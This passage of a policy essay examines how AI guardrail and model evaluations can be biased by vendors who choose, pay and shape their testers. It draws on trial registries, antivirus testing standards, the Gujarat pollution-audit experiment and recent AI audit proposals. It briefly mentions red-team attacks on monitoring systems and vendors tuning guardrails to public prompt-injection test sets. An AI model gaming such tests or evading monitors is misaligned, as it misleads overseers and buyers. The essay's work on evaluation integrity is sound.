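Those 35 trials appeared in journals despite the registration policy. Late registration is another weakness. Of 417 trials in the same study, 96 were unregistered or registered only after researchers had begun collecting data on the main outcome. The researchers could have switched that outcome without leaving a record of the change.

Researchers can also edit a ClinicalTrials.gov entry at any time. The registry keeps the old versions, but its main page shows the latest one. Registration therefore makes outcome switching detectable, but a reader has to check the entry for changes to find it.

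The law on reporting results has been even weaker. Decker and Ottaviani found that only 43.5% of the completed or terminated drug trials they considered had posted any results, though the law may not have covered all of them. Fines can exceed $10,000 a day, but by April 2023 the FDA had issued four notices of non-compliance and had not fined anyone.

### The antivirus industry's testing protocol

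The security industry already has a version of preregistration. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) is a nonprofit founded in 2008 to improve the testing of antivirus products. Its members approved a draft standard in 2017, according to Global Security Mag's *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards*. To comply, a lab must notify AMTSO and publish a detailed test plan before testing begins, according to TechTarget. Vendors can then review the plan and point out problems.

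This can prevent honest mistakes, such as testing a product with the wrong settings. But it also gives the companies being tested a say in how the test works. Schwabe's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO* notes that vendors outnumber testers in the organisation.

One of those testers, NSS Labs, sued AMTSO and three of its members (CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET) in September 2018. NSS Labs claimed the vendors were using a nominally voluntary standard to boycott it. According to Competition Policy International's *NSS Labs Files Antitrust Suit Against Multiple Cybersecurity Vendors*, the complaint alleged they had threatened not to do business with testers who voted against the standard. NSS Labs also objected to licence terms that stopped anyone from testing a product without the vendor's permission.

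NSS Labs had also made mistakes. TechTarget reported that in a 2019 settlement it retracted the unfavourable results it had published for CrowdStrike's Falcon, admitted that they were incomplete and apologised. It had run public tests on copies of Falcon bought through a reseller, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'*. CrowdStrike had a legitimate reason to want to review the test plan, because a vendor's review might have caught some of the problems.

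A judge dismissed the antitrust claims in August 2019, partly because NSS Labs hadn't shown how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market. NSS Labs filed an amended complaint in October and withdrew it in December, according to Wilson Sonsini (2019), the law firm that represented Symantec. Law360's *Cyber Lab Drops Antitrust Suit Against Standards Org* reported that NSS Labs credited AMTSO with "positive steps". The case therefore ended without a trial on whether the vendors had used the standard against testers they disliked.

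The dispute matters for AI because the same companies could shape the rules. CrowdStrike is now buying firms that test and protect AI systems. An AI registry could let vendors comment publicly on a plan but leave every decision to the tester. It should also withhold the test items from vendors, since a vendor with a few weeks' notice could adjust its product to pass.

### Proposals for AI, and very few cases

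Several groups proposed preregistration for AI evaluations in 2026. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases. Evaluators register their goals, methods and analysis plan at the end of the third phase, before collecting data, and explain any departures from the plan in the final report. The registration can be private, shared with selected reviewers, or public. Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six examples, but five are existing studies that they fitted to it afterwards and the sixth is hypothetical.

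*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for preregistering behavioural experiments and shows why they need one. Vaccaro tested whether AI models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying details such as the model, the instructions and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could even pick three models that all agreed and present them as a check on one another.

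Governments have been more cautious. *Best Practice*, a 2026 guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls preregistration best practice, but only in its glossary. It defines the term as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments before work on the model begins. The definition doesn't require evaluators to publish the plan, so this kind of preregistration may improve their work without helping outsiders find missing results. The guide also doesn't cover tests of safeguards, which are the tests that guardrail vendors run.

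The UK's AI Security Institute is the clearest case of a tester that already uses preregistration. According to Carro and colleagues, the institute said in 2024 that it did so to speed up its work while maintaining quality. A web search in early December 2026 found no guardrail comparison that a vendor had publicly preregistered. Some may exist, but the practice is clearly rare.

### Running the test before registering it

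A vendor can often run an AI test in secret, register it, and then run it again. Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need preregistration more, because cost no longer discourages researchers from trying many versions.

She's right about the need, but a registration date alone won't meet it. In the earlier example, a vendor has 27 possible tests, and its guardrail has a fair score of 70% and a best score of about 80%. If the vendor registers the winning test and repeats it on the same messages, it will get about 80% again. Using new messages of the same kind will bring the score only slightly closer to 70% if most of the variation comes from the kind of test. If the kind of test accounts for four-fifths of the variance between results, and luck in the sample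 accounts for the rest, the new score will average about 78%.

Vaccaro's template therefore asks researchers to disclose how many versions they tried beforehand and whether the results influenced the plan. A vendor could lie about this, but the lie would be on record. For hosted products, a competitor's usage records might also provide an independent check by showing whether the vendor's account had sent thousands of messages to the product before the registration date.

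Evaluators also need to adjust instructions and settings before they can test a product fairly, and the International Network suggests doing this on separate data. As a starting point, it recommends using 70% to 80% of the items for adjustments and keeping the rest for the reported result. This prevents a tester from tuning a product to the items that decide its score. It doesn't prevent a vendor from choosing a favourable test set, so someone with no stake in the result should choose the set after the vendor has finalised its product.

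Sharing the code and data afterwards is a weaker substitute for preregistration. As Vaccaro points out, it lets others repeat the published test but doesn't reveal the tests that came before it.

### Models that change during the test

A company can update a hosted guardrail during a test. The International Network warns that providers can also alter how they run a model, for example by storing its numbers less precisely, which can change its answers. The model may keep the same name after such a change.

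A registration can require exact version numbers and a short testing period for all products. Testers can send the same small set of messages at the beginning and end of that period to check whether a product has changed. They should decide in advance how to respond to a change, because a tester who decides afterwards can rerun only the comparisons that went badly. Vaccaro's template allows staged plans of this kind, in which researchers may change the test if they wrote the rule for changing it beforehand.

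### Keeping test items secret with a hash

Publishing the test messages in advance would let vendors train their products on them. Testers can avoid this by instead publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file of messages. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

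A tester would use it as follows:

1. Finish the file of messages and labels, and add a long random string to it.
2. Publish the file's hash in the registration.
3. Run the test.
4. Release the file, or show it to an auditor, who recalculates the hash and checks that it matches.

The random string stops people from confirming a guess about the file's contents. Without it, anyone who suspected the file was a well-known public test set could hash that set and compare the codes.

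A matching hash proves that the tester didn't change the messages or labels after registering them. It doesn't prove that the labels are right, that the tester reported the scores correctly, or that the vendor hadn't already tried the same file. A vendor could also register 20 hashes and later reveal only the file on which it won. A registry could discourage this by listing every hash under the vendor's name and marking those whose files haven't been revealed.

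The guardrail leaderboard *AgentShield Benchmark*, which lets vendors run the tests themselves and return signed results, goes further by also locking in the product being tested. The vendor must commit to a hash of its model before the benchmark's authority reveals the random seed that selects the test cases. According to *AgentShield Benchmark*, this prevents cherry-picking, tampering, forgery and swapping one model for another.

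Those claims are too strong. All 537 test cases are public, so a vendor can train on every one before committing to anything, and random selection won't prevent that. A signature shows who sent the results, but it doesn't alone show that the committed model produced them. A vendor might also abandon a run after an unlucky draw, so the authority would need to publish every commitment, including those that never led to a result.

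Other tools are at an early stage. PRML, for example, time-stamps the criteria for an AI evaluation before the results exist. By August 2026 it had a public registry, but its developer was still raising money on Manifund to finish the specification and pay for an independent security review.

Some plans, such as a method for getting a model to help make a weapon, are too dangerous to publish even after the test. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* warns that a registry could draw attention to hazardous research and would miss private work. For dangerous plans, an evaluator could publish only the hash and give the plan itself to a trusted body. The public would then know the test existed and could ask what happened to it.

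### Exploratory work

Evaluators can't plan in detail how to find a weakness they don't yet know about. When a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems, they presumably chose each attack based on the results of the previous one. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol is poorly suited to purely exploratory work and to evaluations with very short deadlines.

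Evaluators can still register the limits of a search, such as how many hours they will spend and which systems they will attack, and promise to report the results even if they find nothing. Without that promise, readers will hear mainly about the searches that succeeded. After finding an attack, evaluators can register a separate test of how often it works on new requests. Vaccaro recommends this kind of follow-up for any surprising result.

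Much commercial testing isn't exploratory. Before testing DeepSeek R1, for example, Cisco could have registered the sample size, the scoring rule, the list of models and the headline comparison.

### A sample registration for a guardrail comparison

The example below is for the invented company that sells Guardrail A. It has hired a university lab to run the test.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Interest | We sell Guardrail A and are paying for this test. |
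| Earlier tests | Since January 2026 we have run 14 comparisons of Guardrail A with these competitors. It came first in nine. All 14 results are attached. |
| Products and versions | Guardrail A 4.1, Guardrail B 2.7, Guardrail C 5.0, and Guardrail D as its maker supplies it online. The lab will run all four between 1 and 3 March 2027. |
| Changes during the test | The lab will send each product the same 200 messages at the start and end. If more than 2% of any product's answers change, it will repeat the whole test once and report both runs. |
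| Data | The lab has collected 2,000 prompt injections and 10,000 harmless messages. We have not seen them. The file's hash is attached, and the lab will release the file with the results. |
| Labelling | Two lab employees labelled each message before running any product. A third settled disagreements. The instructions are attached. |
| Thresholds | The lab will use 5,000 harmless messages to set A, B and D to a false-positive rate of 1%, then measure the rate on the other 5,000. C has no adjustable threshold, so the lab will compare it with A set to C's rate. |
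| Missing answers | If a product gives no answer after three tries, the lab will count the message as allowed. |
| Main outcome | The difference in recall between A and each competitor on all 2,000 attacks. We will say that A won only if the 95% interval for each of the three differences is entirely above zero. |
| Other analyses | Recall for each type of attack, and speed. We will label any further analysis as exploratory. |
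| Duty to publish | The lab will publish all the results by 30 April 2027, whoever wins. We can't delay or stop publication. If we cancel the test, the lab will announce this and publish any results it has. |

With 2,000 attacks and recall of about 80%, the margin of error on each difference would be about 2.5 percentage points, assuming the products' misses are unrelated. A lead of one message, like DKnownAI's over AWS on harmless messages, wouldn't count as a win.

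Someone other than the vendor has to be responsible for publishing the results. American drug companies have been legally required to report trial results for years, yet many trials still have none on the registry. In AI evaluations, the testing lab already has the results, so the vendor can't withhold them by doing nothing. AI vendors also publish on their own websites, where no editor can reject an unregistered test, so most would accept terms like these only if customers insisted on registration.

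The vendor in this example still made several choices that could favour it. It picked the competitors and the type of attack after 14 earlier comparisons had shown where its product did well. It also picked the lab and pays the lab's fee, so the lab has a reason to please it.

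## Does it help to change who pays and chooses the evaluator?

A more drastic remedy than preregistration is to stop the company under test from choosing the evaluator or paying it directly. Researchers have tried this in a randomised experiment, though with auditors who measured pollution from Indian factories rather than AI evaluators.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, many heavily polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for the year's audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably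 making up readings.

The researchers and the regulator took 473 plants and randomly moved about half to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
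4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. In repeat measurements, 41% met it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 of every 100 readings as legal. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5 in 100.

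Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported violations more often at the plants that hadn't chosen them. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (95% interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41), almost entirely because the dirtiest plants polluted less. These plants were the most likely to face the harshest penalties, such as having their electricity cut off, because the regulator mostly reserved them for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

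In each of the two years, about three in ten plants under the new system still filed no audit, about the same share as before. Some claimed the rule didn't apply to them.

### Which of the four changes worked?

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. It also can't show what happens when audited companies fund the central pool, because the researchers raised the money themselves.

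Reported pollution at the plants in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This comparison is weaker than the main one because every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors whose clients had recently had a repeat measurement became more accurate, even at plants that still chose and paid them. If so, surprise checks might help in markets where nobody can change who pays.

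The researchers argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Paying auditors from a central pool does little if the plant can still choose a lenient one, and assigning auditors at random does little if the fee is too low to cover the work.

Letting vendors choose their evaluators can distort results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten labs test guardrails, and their usual methods produce recall figures with a standard deviation of 5 points. A vendor that knows which lab gives the highest figures and hires it will gain about 1.54 × 5, or 7.7 points, on average. If someone else picks the lab at random, the expected gain is zero. One lab's figure will still typically be about 5 points too high or too low, but averaging the figures from two randomly picked labs reduces this to about 3.5.

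The repeat measurements would be harder to copy in AI. A second team in Gujarat could sample the same chimney to check the first reading, but two honest labs that write their own test messages may get different results. Paying labs a bonus for agreeing with each other could push them all towards the same familiar test sets. It would be better for the administrator of an AI scheme to choose the test sets, then use repeat checks to catch wrong settings and doubtful labels.

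An auditor who files fewer reports is also less likely to face a repeat check. If each reading has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of facing at least one check. An AI evaluator that writes one large report a year would face only a 20% chance. But there are so few leading developers that an administrator could check every report.

### Credit ratings paid for by issuers and by investors

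Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the company issuing the debt and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

Like Oostrom's comparison of the same drugs under different sponsors, this comparison rules out the possibility that one agency rated better companies. Nobody assigned the payment models at random, though, and the agencies may have differed in other ways. The link with the amount of business at stake is stronger evidence, because a fixed difference in method wouldn't easily explain it.

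Investors aren't neutral either, since one who already owns a company's bonds may not welcome a downgrade. Similarly, businesses that paid for tests of a guardrail they had already bought might not welcome a poor result.

### Proposals to change the arrangement for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal led by Miles Brundage, keeps a private market in auditors but restricts it. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between developers and auditors would face a cooling-off period, which would address hiring discussions like those during METR's assessment of Anthropic. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

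The proposal calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but until someone finds one, auditors would still depend on developers for their next contract. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the proposal, and all three organizations could expect work from such a system.

Kalkar and colleagues go further and want a law that makes AI companies pay into a common fund. An administrator would use it to hire independent verification organisations, which check AI systems against set requirements. The company under test could object to the administrator's choice only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. A separately governed oversight body would license these organisations and could revoke a licence for poor work.

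Evaluators would earn the same whether their findings were reassuring or alarming, with no bonus for finding more failures. They also couldn't sell repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate. These rules address the incentive to exaggerate danger, which most proposals don't consider, as well as the incentive to play it down.

The evaluators would still have to please the administrator, who would be their customer. Kalkar and colleagues would have them compete for work by submitting detailed plans, so an evaluator might learn which kind of plan the administrator likes. A random draw among qualified bidders would reduce this problem. Most of the bodies in the scheme don't exist yet, and Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation groups that might apply for the work.

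*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a similar fund that would not depend on legislation. Leading developers might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would provide the initial money.

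A voluntary fund protects an assessor from losing a particular client, but the contributors can still stop paying if they dislike the results in general. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms, has this weakness. Meta can't take back the initial $130 million it put into a trust for the board, and the trustees must consent before anyone ends a board member's contract. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

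Governments could also test AI systems themselves, which removes commercial pressure but adds political pressure. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models, for instance, the Commerce Secretary used the results to promote American AI. In a mixed arrangement, the government would choose the evaluator and the company would pay. Britain's financial regulator can already order an outside review of a firm, appoint the reviewer and make the firm pay.

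### What the Illinois law says about independence

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York only ask such developers to describe how they use outside assessors (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*).

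The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits from 2028. Under section 10(d), the developer hires the auditor and may pay it, but can't make the payment or its size depend on the results. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reads this as banning any financial tie except the audit fee. The auditor's report must list any conflicts of interest that the people who worked on it have.

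These rules would stop a developer from hiring an auditor it partly owns. Like AEF-1's rule on control, they don't clearly cover an auditor partly owned by a competitor. An auditor who is negotiating for a job with the developer would apparently only have to be included in the list of conflicts.

The section also doesn't limit how long an auditor can serve the same developer, or stop a developer from replacing an auditor after a critical report. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which may fill some gaps, but a critical auditor could still lose next year's fee. Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat and was replaced.

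The audit is also narrow, and the auditor could complete it without testing a model. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework and the law's reporting rules, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details from the report before publishing it and sending it to the state, but it must explain the redactions.

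The fine for skipping the audit is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The state could strengthen the arrangement without raising taxes. Levi and colleagues note that its emergency management agency can already charge developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. An amendment could let the agency also collect audit fees from them and choose the auditor at random from an approved list.

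### What the EU's code of practice requires

The European Union's rules for outside evaluators are in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which AI developers can sign. Unlike the Illinois law, the code calls for tests of the models themselves. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have independent external evaluators evaluate their models. A developer is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator.

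The developer therefore appoints the evaluator, and can be excused from outside testing if it fails to find one. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, recommended a stricter version, in which a developer would be exempt only after a four-week search had found nobody suitable.

The EU's AI Office, which checks whether developers comply with the AI Act, is working out what "independent" should mean for evaluators. In July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a draft system for scoring evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence".

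Taken literally, that would rule out any evaluator that needs the developer's fee. A score could instead show the difference between an evaluator that gets 5% of its income from a single developer and one that gets 60%. The AI Office chose the participants partly for their experience in testing models, so organisations that it may later score have helped shape the criteria, much as evaluators helped write AEF-1. The published report gives only the office's current views, which may change.

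### Would any of this cover a vendor's marketing test?

The table sets out how each arrangement works. Where a proposal doesn't specify who could dismiss the evaluator, the entry gives the likeliest reading.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects | Who can dismiss | Main conflict left | Covers a vendor's marketing test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Unsettled; the developer for now | The developer, within standard terms | The developer; an oversight body could end accreditation | The next contract | No |
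| Kalkar and colleagues | AI companies, by law | Fund administrator | Fund administrator or oversight body | Pleasing the administrator | No, but it could test a guardrail in use |
| Koivula and Tlaie | Developers, voluntarily | The fund | The fund | Developers can stop contributing | No |
| Government testing | Taxpayers | The government | The government | Politics | Only if the government tests the same products |
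| Illinois law | The developer | The developer | The developer | Next year's fee | No |
| EU code | Probably the developer | The developer | Probably the developer | The next appointment | No |

A company of any size that sells guardrails but doesn't train very large models falls outside the Illinois law. The EU requirements apply only to evaluations under the code (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). The new rules therefore cover developers that already give outside evaluators access, but not the guardrail market, where eight of nine vendors ranked first in their own tests.

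Kalkar and colleagues come closest to covering that market, because they want evaluations of deployed AI systems as well as the models behind them. They suggest that businesses make independent evaluation part of buying AI tools. A bank could then ask for a test of its chatbot with the guardrail switched on. The vendor could still publish any comparison it liked, but the bank would have the independent test, which is better evidence.

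Buyers could also set up their own version of the Gujarat system. If 20 banks each paid $10,000 a year, they would have $200,000 to test the leading guardrails. An administrator would pick a lab at random, choose the test sets and publish every result. Some banks would probably read the results without paying, and those that had already bought a guardrail might not want to learn that it was weak. But none of them would gain from a false ranking the way a vendor does.

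### Objections to taking the choice away

Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that there may be too few qualified evaluators. With only two candidates, a random draw would still prevent developers from shopping for an evaluator, but both candidates might have the same friends and assumptions. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it needed, probably because it paid better. This is encouraging, but those auditors were already qualified. Training people to test advanced AI models will take longer, and interface argues that guaranteed demand would give new organisations a reason to enter.

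CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that a representative of TechNet, a technology industry group, objected to private auditors making "highly subjective determinations" about safety. She had a point, since AI auditors mostly lack the kind of numerical limits that Gujarat's auditors worked with. But it matters more who chose the auditor when judgement plays a larger part, as the forensic experts' scores showed. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, which seems better than forcing a pass or a fail.

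With rotation, each new evaluator has to learn how a developer's systems work. Rotation also isn't enough by itself. Gujarat's old rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and false reports were still common. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year. A non-renewable three-year term would give an evaluator time to learn and remove the hope of reappointment, but the evaluator could still hope for a job with the developer.

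Governments have their own interests, and a minister who chooses the evaluator may be no better than a developer who does. Random assignment can partly address this. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat introduced software in 2015 that assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can decide who audits which plant. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* adds that the new rules include fixed fees and repeat checks by experts. J-PAL, whose members wrote the study, gives no figures on whether audits have stayed accurate since. Random assignment also can't stop a government from choosing which evaluators are eligible or withholding the results.

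The last objection is cost. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and that the benefits of cleaner air and water were about $7,300, but they describe these figures as far from definitive. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI. Large developers could easily afford the contributions that Koivula and Tlaie propose. A start-up selling its first guardrail might not be able to afford an equal share, so a fund that covered security vendors would need to charge them according to revenue.
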